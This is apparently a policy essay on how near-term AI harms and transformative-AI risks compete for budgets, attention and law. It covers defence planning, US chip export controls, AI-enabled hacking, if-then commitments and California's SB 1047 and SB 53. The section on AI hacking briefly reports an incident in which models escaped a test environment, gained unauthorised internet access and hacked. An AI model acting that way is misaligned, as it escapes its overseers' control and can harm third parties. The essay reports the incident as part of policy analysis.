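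Nobody seems to have counted how bills or grants in 2025 and 2026 were divided between present and extreme risks. *Worldwide AI ethics* sorted 200 sets of AI guidelines by whether they dealt with short-term problems, long-term problems or both, and someone could do the same for laws each year. For now there are only examples, such as the £15 million fund for alignment research that Britain's AI safety institute launched in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. The fund diverted money from present harms only if the government would otherwise have spent it on a problem such as bias in hiring software. The $100 million political fund in the newsletter's title was about five times as large, and its backers wanted to promote AI.

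### When the two compete

Most of the time, concern about one AI risk seems to increase concern about others, which makes these concerns complements rather than substitutes in economists' terms. Someone who learns of a new way AI could be dangerous has little reason to think its known dangers have shrunk, and may trust AI companies less about everything. An agency that hires engineers to test models for catastrophic abilities can also ask them to test for bias. Open Philanthropy funded CSET through a programme on advanced AI, and the money paid for advice on visas and export controls.

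The effect on present harms also depends on whether total spending can grow. Suppose a government spends £100 million on AI risks, £80 million of it on present harms. In response to warnings about catastrophe, it raises the total to £150 million, and the share for present harms falls from 80 to 60 percent. Present harms now get £90 million, £10 million more than before. Had the total stayed at £100 million, the same fall in share would have meant £20 million less for present harms. A critic who looked only at shares would conclude in both cases that the warnings had drawn money away from present harms.

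Some totals cannot grow, at least in the short run:

- **A fixed budget.** Once a legislature has set an agency's spending for the year, a new team for frontier models has to take staff or money from something else.
- **One hearing.** A senator with five minutes to question the head of an AI company can ask about copyright or about loss of control, and will have trouble doing justice to both.
- **One clause.** A definition in a bill either covers the models now on sale or leaves them out. The White House's voluntary commitments of 2023, which applied only to models stronger than any then available, are the best example of present systems losing out this way.

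Not all experts choose extreme risks when they have to prioritize. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6 percent.

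More time and money would ease the competition for them, but would not resolve a conflict between policies, such as the tension Collins described between openness and security.

Counting hours and pounds also cannot establish that anyone has been distracted, because distraction implies turning to something less important. Even one hearing on catastrophe is a waste if the chance of it is negligible, but a hearing that displaces one on copyright may be time well spent if the chance is 10 percent. People who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore still disagree about distraction, even if they agree on how much time and money each issue receives.

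### Whether present harms crowd out the long-term question

Some people who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint, that campaigns about present harms take talent and money from alignment research, or that quarrels over AI ethics made the Trump administration distrust the word "safety". The experiments do not rule this out, because news of present harms could displace fear of catastrophe even if warnings about catastrophe leave other worries intact. Hoes and Gilardi's article gives effect sizes only for the headlines about catastrophe. But they also had a group that read about present harms, and they have published their data, so someone could check whether that reading reduced fear of catastrophe.

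Present harms do seem to move people to act more than extreme risks do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letter, the statement on extinction and the British summit, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

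Trippenbach and colleagues see this as an opportunity. They want campaigners to talk about everyday harms so that voters demand rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. The two concerns would then be complements in politics as well as in opinion. The risk is that the resulting laws address only everyday harms. A law that keeps chatbots away from children might do nothing about a model that escapes its developers' control, and legislators who have just passed such a law may feel they have dealt with AI.

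The events of September 2026 also give some reason to doubt their advice. Ten months after they wrote that talking about extinction was a poor way to reach the public, a warning about extinction dominated the news, and Reuters found that 55 percent of Americans thought slowing AI development would be a good thing. But telling a pollster this takes much less effort than joining a campaign, and the polls were taken within weeks of the resignation.

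## Whether defence planning needs one strategy or two

Armed forces must commit money long before anyone knows which forecast about AI is right. A new class of submarine takes more than a decade to design and build, so a government that orders one now is guessing what AI will be able to do in the 2040s. If mixing the conversations about near-term AI policy and transformative AI does harm, defence budgets are a good place to look for it.

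### Deferral, urgent business and small improvements

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, said in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that Pentagon officials excused their neglect of present AI by telling themselves that "everything will change with AGI". He doubted that AGI would arrive as a single event. AI was improving quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and even a superintelligence would have its effects through existing organisations. He said the Pentagon already knew that AI mattered and now had to act.

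Danzig's main example is computer security, the subject of his *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025). AI can help people both attack and defend software. Whether attackers or defenders gain more in the end, Danzig expects the first country that uses a new ability to have a large but brief advantage. A country that repairs its systems before an enemy attacks them is much safer than one that waits three years for a better tool.

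Danzig had seen this kind of waiting before. In the 1990s he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, but some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat, which the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg called a fantasy. Danzig also mentioned the early nuclear age, when people thought atomic weapons had made strong conventional forces unnecessary, but later found that they still needed those forces for smaller conflicts.

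Danzig compares AI to the shift from feudalism to capitalism and thinks it could cause changes of that size in less than a decade. But he doesn't think anyone can predict those changes with much confidence. He thinks the best preparation is to hire experts, practise adopting new tools and build relationships with AI companies now.

He also described the opposite failure, in which commanders with munitions to send to Ukraine put immediate readiness first and leave new technology to programmes that will deliver in the distant future. Few people plan for the months and years in between, although AI changes on that timescale.

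Collins, who helped write President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, co-hosted the interview and described a third failure. When he asked people in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies about AI, they would agree that it was "going to be a really big deal" and then name one process that AI might speed up by 30 percent within 18 months. Collins heard this response more often than the belief that AGI would transform everything at once. Danzig agreed that this was a problem and recalled that when IBM introduced the personal computer, his law firm thought it would be great for word processing.

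Making one step 30 percent faster can shorten the whole process by much less. Suppose the Pentagon takes 100 days to approve a purchase, and analysts spend 20 of them reading documents. If AI cuts the reading time by 30 percent, approval takes 94 days. Asking why approval needs so many documents might save far more time.

Keeping the two conversations apart would help most with deferral, as when an official puts off repairing a network because AGI may soon change everything. Whether to make the repair is a question about current software, and what AI might do in 2032 is a poor reason to leave a known weakness unfixed in 2026.

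Planners would probably become more absorbed in urgent business, since the long-term question could easily end up with nobody responsible for it. Danzig saw a similar problem in cyber security. The Army argues for land warfare and the Navy for sea power, but the United States has no separate cyber force, so cyber gets too little weight in budgets and promotions. Transformative AI would need its own office for the same reason.

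Separation's effect on the tendency to settle for small improvements is harder to predict. Someone told to think only about present AI may take present procedures as fixed and look for ways to speed them up. But the favourite comparison in the near-term conversation is electricity, which suggests a more ambitious approach, because factory owners gained most from it after they had redesigned their buildings. Separation makes the tendency worse only if people assume that "near-term" means "minor".

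Some mistakes have nothing to do with AGI. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter reports that companies have marketed language models to the Pentagon as immediate replacements for intelligence analysts, although the models still make things up. Critics have exaggerated in the other direction. Several studies found that ordinary models escalated simulated crises unpredictably, often to nuclear war, but Panter and a co-author found that merely telling a model to "be cautious" significantly reduced the escalation. Few commanders would rely on that instruction alone, but its effect shows how much such results depend on the set-up. Panter wants the Pentagon to test products itself, which would help correct both exaggerations.

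### What each camp would buy

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps, each with its own priorities.

| Camp | What it expects | What it would buy or build | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | AGI soon, with lasting power for the first country to have it | Huge data centres for training models; electricity from any source that is quick to build; stocks of advanced chips; protection for key researchers and suppliers | Other long-term defence projects, perhaps including the next fighter and attack submarine |
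| Marathoners | Gradual and uneven change, with no AGI by 2030 and perhaps none ever | Smaller data centres near users; solar power, batteries and later new reactors; science education; partnerships with countries such as India | Little outright, since they would judge AI projects case by case |
| Sceptics | AGI decades away, if it comes at all | Ships and long-range weapons; training in digital literacy | Large bets on AGI, and any AI without a proven use |

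The sprinters would gamble the most with the rest of the armed forces. If AGI did not arrive, the United States could have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and cancelled weapons it turned out to need. Webster thinks the sceptics' plan is riskier still, because it leaves the United States few ways to recover if China pulls ahead in AI.

Webster recommends the marathon for now, mainly because the government could speed up or slow down as the evidence changed. This works only if the government sees the evidence in time. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 was hard to detect in public models, and Anthropic had recognised an earlier acceleration only afterwards. A government without access to companies' internal data might switch to a sprint a year late.

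The three camps also overlap. Webster lists Narayanan and Kapoor as sceptics, but they expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, over several decades. That forecast fits the marathoners' programme of adoption better than it fits a budget for ships and missiles.

Private investors pay for most of the sprint. By Webster's figures, they put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, while the federal government's budget for AI research was $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The government's larger choices are about data-centre permits, electricity, chips, and how many weapons programmes to sacrifice.

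CNAS's *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024) comes close to proposing two strategies at once. It criticised Biden's memorandum for basing most of the country's AI strategy on uncertain forecasts about frontier models. It recommended that the government promote frontier models and other uses of AI "in equal measure", including narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. An equal split is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it gives no guidance on when to change the proportions.

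### Whether chasing AGI slows adoption

Horowitz and Kahn, two of the three scholars who warned about overhyping AI in 2021, argued in 2025 that the United States could lose the more important contest to adopt AI by racing to build AGI. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which Vandenbroeck republished, they point out that researchers do not agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the race ends. Even a transformative model would have to spread through the economy, as earlier inventions did. For example, the German engineer Nikolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford became the dominant early carmaker because it was better at production.

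Horowitz and Kahn argue that China has understood this better. It is also investing in AGI, but its government wants AI in widespread use in particular industries by 2027. They want Washington to train public employees to use AI, modernise its data systems and spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon.

Horowitz and Kahn show that Washington was talking about AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and in July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. But Horowitz and Kahn do not identify an adoption project that lost money or staff as a result.

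Horowitz and Kahn themselves attribute slow adoption to more ordinary problems. Government departments keep their data apart, and their procedures are slow. Companies have similar trouble, and 88 percent of their pilot projects never reach full use, according to surveys the essay cites. These problems would exist even if nobody had heard of AGI. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that investment in research and electricity helps with both adoption and AGI. The two aims compete more directly for chips and power, because a data centre training the next model cannot use the same chips to run existing models for customers.

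Some of their technical doubts are out of date. They wrote in 2025 that the best models still suffered from shallow reasoning, which is hard to maintain after AI's progress in mathematics during 2026. Their argument about adoption doesn't depend on those doubts, though, because a model that can prove theorems still cannot use Pentagon records scattered across incompatible systems. Sebastian Mallaby made a similar point at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that having the best model on a laboratory's server was not enough, because armed forces and companies would struggle to use it.

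Kahl and Mitre divide the contest with China into five races and propose different measures for each:

- **Innovation.** This is the race to AGI. The government should follow progress in both countries, help AI laboratories get power and talent, and protect their work from theft.
- **National security.** Agencies should develop uses for AI together with the companies, and test frontier models for dangers as well as for military value.
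- **The economy.** Tax credits and grants could bring AI and robots into factories, while the government retrains workers who lose their jobs.
- **The world's AI infrastructure.** The United States should help poorer countries pay for data centres and cloud computing so that they do not have to rely on China.
- **The race to the bottom.** Both countries would lose if competition made them careless about safety. Governments should practise for disasters and cooperate with each other in a few areas.

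Kahl and Mitre thought the United States might have a narrow lead in the first race but was in a much weaker position in the other four. A measure that helps in one race can do harm in another. Selling advanced chips to a friendly country may spread American infrastructure but leave fewer chips for American laboratories, and hurrying to AGI may make the race to the bottom worse.

The list also suggests that the Pentagon can have a single strategy for present and transformative AI, since it has one budget and its plans for both draw on the same chips, engineers and contacts with companies. But each measure needs a stated purpose and its own test of success. Without these, officials cannot tell whether a measure is working, as has already happened with chips.

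### What the chip controls are for

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Officials have since given several reasons for the restrictions, and in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner complained of "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal. The three main goals require different rules.

| Goal | Rule that would serve it | Test of success |
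|---|---|---|
| Deny China military uses and tools of repression | Restrict particular buyers and uses, including the small chips in drones | Chinese forces and police have fewer effective AI systems |
| Slow China's progress towards AGI | Limit the total computing power that Chinese developers can buy, rent or smuggle | The best Chinese models fall further behind |
| Keep American companies' market share | Sell widely, perhaps holding back the newest chips | More of the world runs on American chips |

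Officials first emphasised military uses and human rights, but Toner pointed out that the controls did not fit those aims very well. Drones carry much smaller chips than data centres use, and police can use facial recognition without a large computing cluster. She thought the controls made most sense as a way to slow China's most advanced AI, which does need large numbers of the best chips. The third goal came from David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser. Kahl and Mitre quote him as saying that the United States would be winning if 80 percent of the world used American technology.

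Officials with different goals can judge the same sale in opposite ways. By November 2026 several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An official who cares about market share would call that a success, while one who wants to slow Chinese AGI would call it a failure. Someone worried about drones would learn very little from it.

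Toner thinks the vagueness made the controls easier to adopt. Opposition to China was one of the few things people in Washington agreed on, so they could support a measure that would hurt China without agreeing on its purpose. In Stix and Maas's terms, this was an incompletely theorised agreement. It proved as brittle as they had warned, because it did not help the Trump administration decide which chips China could buy.

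By early December 2026 the result was a mix of looser and tighter rules. Since January the government has considered each application to sell H200s to China separately. It approved ten Chinese customers and imposed a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne reports that Beijing had restricted imports and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

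A stricter rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that buyers there will pass chips on. Many American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt. The rule also formally abolishes most of the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. That scheme included controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

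Congress may go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of export bills for the annual defence package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). One of them would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the package.

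Scott's committee also questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that day. Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Scott had opened the session by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Smuggling could jeopardise national security by improving Chinese weapons or by bringing Chinese AGI closer, and Congress would need different rules for each.

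Most of these measures have an intelligible purpose on their own. The rule on data centres makes sense mainly as a way to slow advanced AI, because a developer can train a model just as well on rented chips as on its own. The H200 licences better suit the goal of market share. The tariff raises money, which none of the three goals requires. Abolishing the controls on model weights is odd if the aim is to slow China down, since anyone who obtained the weights of an American model could use it without paying to train it. Nobody can judge whether the overall policy is working until the government decides which of these purposes comes first.

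Toner also favoured restricting China's access to chipmaking machinery, another measure that could serve more than one goal. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, so China cannot turn to another supplier. Without these machines, China stays dependent on American chips, which helps American companies and makes limits on chip sales more effective. Toner thought officials had enforced the machinery controls poorly because the argument about chips took up so much of their attention.

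### How the race reached Washington

Transformer traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could not keep up without billions of dollars in public money. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Defence contractors also used the threat of China to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

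In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration announced its chip controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several of the officials behind the controls had worked at CSET. After ChatGPT, some of Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. In 2024, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gave similar reasons for beating China.

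President Trump's advisers still described AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Biden's advisers had used the race as a reason to restrict chip sales. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* points out that Sacks used it to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

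Transformer puts much of the blame on technology companies, which could use the idea of a race with China to win contracts and resist regulation. But the people who feared AGI also had influence. Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and CSET, and Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder too. Companies with a commercial motive can also sincerely believe in the race, so the history of the idea doesn't show whether China is really racing.

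Public evidence suggests that China is not treating a race to AGI as a national priority. Transformer found no mention of AGI in China's main plan for adopting AI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop it. According to The Wire China, most influential policy advisers in China doubt that current methods are enough to produce AGI. Webster warns that China could be pursuing AGI in secret, and published plans are weak evidence against that. But a large programme would need a great deal of computing power in one place, and Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to gather it.

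Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the idea of a race is wrong whatever China intends, because AI has no finish line and the leader's discoveries help those behind. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without revealing much about how it worked. Rivals could still see that the approach was worth copying, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could make its lead permanent only by crippling its rival. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance.

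Arbel and Tokson discuss two exceptions. Countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, because rivals cannot easily copy the factories and practical experience those technologies depend on. AI that improves itself might also widen a lead faster than rivals could close it, but Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. METR's findings at Anthropic, published six months later, make the possibility harder to dismiss but do not show that the acceleration will compound.

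Talk of a race has already affected policy on current weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to build AI into various systems, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That might be defensible if coming second meant permanent defeat, but for a program that helps soldiers choose targets, it is closer to an argument for using software that may not do what the soldiers want.

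Official language may make such mistakes more common. Nextgov, the news site that published Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), reported in October that the State Department had ordered "super intelligence" wording in all its official communications. If diplomats must use that phrase for everything from translation software to machines that could outthink humanity, people abroad will have trouble telling whether they are discussing near-term or transformative AI.

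### When AI hacking became a present problem

In 2019 Toner expected machine learning to become important in hacking. This was long-range thinking about a near-term subject, since it did not depend on AGI. By March 2025 a more dramatic version of the question had reached the Senate. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers. He warned that such a model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

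A smaller version of this happened about a year later. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. Under its Project Glasswing programme, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others had anything similar. This gave defenders the kind of temporary advantage that Danzig had described. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

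*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence that month, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. The distinction matters for policy. If AI mainly makes it easier to exploit known flaws, governments should help hospitals and power companies install existing fixes sooner. If it uncovers many unknown flaws, software makers need early access to the best models so that they can find the flaws first.

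Seven months is also a small error for a defence planner. Someone who had followed the trend would have expected Mythos's abilities around November 2026, and would have had to budget for them well before April. So the government had enough warning to begin strengthening its networks, even though nobody could have predicted the month. This supports Danzig's complaint that the Pentagon's problem was acting on what it knew.

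The effects may go beyond theft and disruption. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly failed to achieve the larger strategic results people expected. He thinks the main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which AI will ease. If so, cyber operations, which armed forces have used mainly for limited, tactical purposes, could start to influence the outcome of wars. Hodgson, Horton and Malone, in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (2025), advise governments to decide in advance how they will respond to AI-enabled attacks, without waiting to learn exactly what the systems can do or when.

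AI can also hack without being asked to. CNAS describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and went on to hack. It was the first publicly known case of its kind. Network security specialists would treat it as an intrusion and try to contain it, while people who study transformative AI would want to know why the models had done it. Both groups would need the same records from OpenAI, but a government that strictly separated near-term from long-term work might send the records to only one of them.

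## What each conversation requires of lawmakers and advisers

Officials who deal with present AI and officials who prepare for transformative AI can share records, such as OpenAI's records on its escaped models, but they need different expertise and powers. Judging their work by the same standard would also be unfair.

| | Near-term AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What is this system doing to people, and what would help? | What might later systems do, and what has to be ready by then? |
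| Acceptable evidence | Measured effects, such as payroll records, accident reports and trials | Scenarios, forecasts with stated probabilities, and trends in tests of current models |
| Expertise | People who know the sector, such as nurses, labour economists and network engineers | AI researchers, forecasters, and specialists in weapons and intelligence |
| Responsible bodies | Existing regulators, departments and courts | A technical institute that can test models, with access to senior leaders |
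| Instruments | Product rules, liability, procurement, benefits and training | Disclosure, triggers agreed in advance, protection against theft, reserve plans and treaties |
| What counts as being wrong | The measured effect differs from the expected one | Probabilities turn out badly over many forecasts, or a foreseeable event finds nobody prepared |

Near-term work starts with something people can measure. A hospital regulator can count the sepsis cases that a warning tool misses, and a labour department can look up how many junior programmers have jobs. Most of the necessary powers already exist. Discrimination laws, for example, can apply to an employer whether a manager or a program chose the applicants. But officials have to correct themselves quickly. METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers was out of date within a year, and any rule based on it would have been too. A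 good near-term law specifies which figure would show that it has failed, who will check that figure, and when.

For transformative AI, the effects that matter most have not happened yet. An adviser can still describe several ways AI might develop, give each a probability, and list the signs that would favour one over another. They can do this without believing that superintelligence is close. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Toner said very advanced AI was "likely enough" to deserve a lot of preparation. She distinguished this from thinking it very likely within three or five years.

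Stating a probability lets other people check the forecaster later. One common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.81. A single score means little, but the average over many forecasts shows whom to trust. Nobody will have a long series of AI catastrophes to score, but people can score forecasts of earlier developments, such as a benchmark result by a certain date, as the AI Futures Project did with *AI 2027*.

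### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties a precaution to a capability that models do not yet have. A developer or regulator decides in advance that if a model has that capability, the developer will hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky explained the method in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model whose advice could give a determined person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent this kind of advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer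 that cannot do both should not even keep the model.

People who disagree about when, or whether, a model will need safeguards can accept the same commitment to test models regularly and add safeguards when one needs them. Someone who expects such a model next year gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never exist has agreed to little more than the tests.

The tests are the weak point because nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon. Developers mostly use biology and chemistry questions instead, which are much easier than the task they are worried about. A model that does badly on these questions is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

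Anthropic adopted if-then commitments in 2023, and in May 2025 it began applying stricter safeguards to some models, including programs that block dangerous requests. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge. Anthropic (2026) admitted that it could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models were available before such studies finished.

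That month Anthropic rewrote its policy. It kept its existing safeguards, but it no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable, and it turned some of its own future commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe another fault in the old version. It gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to buy expensive safeguards or stop work. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, now thinks that the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

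Governments cannot plan around a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive, but they could set the triggers themselves. Transformer describes a proposal by prominent researchers for a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. To avoid Anthropic's difficulties, governments would need somebody outside the company to judge the tests, and a response that politicians were willing to carry out.

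Karnofsky also warned that the method does not suit harms that build up through many small incidents. No single event marks when biased hiring becomes serious, for example, so regulators do better to watch for it and react.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner's method begins once a dangerous ability exists or is clearly coming. In her essay against nonproliferation, she points out that the first model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later people can often get the same ability from a gaming chip in a laptop. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, when governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

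Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could watch the large stockpiles at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones.

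For cyberattacks, Toner suggests teaching the operators of power grids and other critical systems what to expect, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biological weapons, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field. Many of these measures do not use AI, and state governments or private companies could start on them without a treaty.

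A buffer is useful only if it gives people enough time to prepare. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software, and a free equivalent of the first dangerous model appears 7 months after it. The hospitals are then exposed for 11 months. Toner proposes lengthening the buffer through earlier warning and delayed release. If tests gave clear warning 8 months before the first model appeared, and developers delayed the free version by 3 months, the hospitals would have their 18 months. Most of the added time comes from the warning, which restricts nobody's freedom.

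Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a buffer of this kind in 2026. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, governments will usually have less than the couple of years Toner describes.

Toner limits the method to misuse of a fixed ability, such as hacking a power grid. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would be enough for such machines. The method is also not meant for slowing or tracking the most advanced systems, where she sees more use for chip controls.

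### Choices that work tolerably in every scenario

The third method is to choose policies that do reasonably well however AI develops. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that American leaders could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those forces might take. They want national security leaders to have plans they can adapt, whether those leaders expect much or little from AI, because a crisis could come this decade. Despite its title, the essay does not ask officials to believe the most alarming forecast.

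Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a 2026 essay by Sullivan, the former National Security Advisor, and a co-author, Feldman. They set out eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI advances to superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing. Spending everything on the most advanced models makes sense if breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy, but otherwise wastes a great deal of money. According to UDLAP Observatorio Global's summary, the essay advises officials to choose the most probable world as a base case and then test each policy against more dangerous ones.

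Suppose, for example, that a government can spend a budget on adopting current AI, on preparing for transformative AI, or on both, and that its advisers score each plan out of 10 in two scenarios. The scores here are invented. The last column gives each plan's largest regret, which is the most it falls short of the best plan in either scenario.

| Plan | Slow progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
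|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption only | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Preparation only | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Mixture | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The mixture is never the best plan, but it always comes close. A government that wants to avoid a large mistake would choose it, and would not need to agree on a forecast first.

Probabilities still matter. If the chance of fast progress is *p*, the average scores are 9 − 8*p* for adoption, 2 + 7*p* for preparation and 7 − *p* for the mixture. The mixture has the highest average only when *p* is between about 29 and 62 percent. An official confident that the chance is 5 percent has good reason to prefer adoption, and one who puts it at 80 percent has good reason to prefer preparation. The method is most useful when advisers' estimates are far apart or nobody trusts them, as is usual with transformative AI. Its results depend heavily on which scenarios the advisers thought to include.

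### SB 1047 and SB 53

California has tried two ways of writing a law for AI models that might cause catastrophes, both in bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed *SB 1047* in 2024 and signed *SB 53* in 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million, and some modified versions | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
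| Safety plan | Before training, the developer must have a written plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down | A large developer must publish a plan, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and follow it |
| Release | Illegal if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Legal, but a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments |
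| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit from 2026 | No compulsory audit; a large developer must explain how it uses outside assessors |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent for later ones | $1 million per violation |

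SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing. SB 53 caps that penalty at $1 million. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener said that SB 1047 had been about safety testing and liability, while SB 53 was about transparency.

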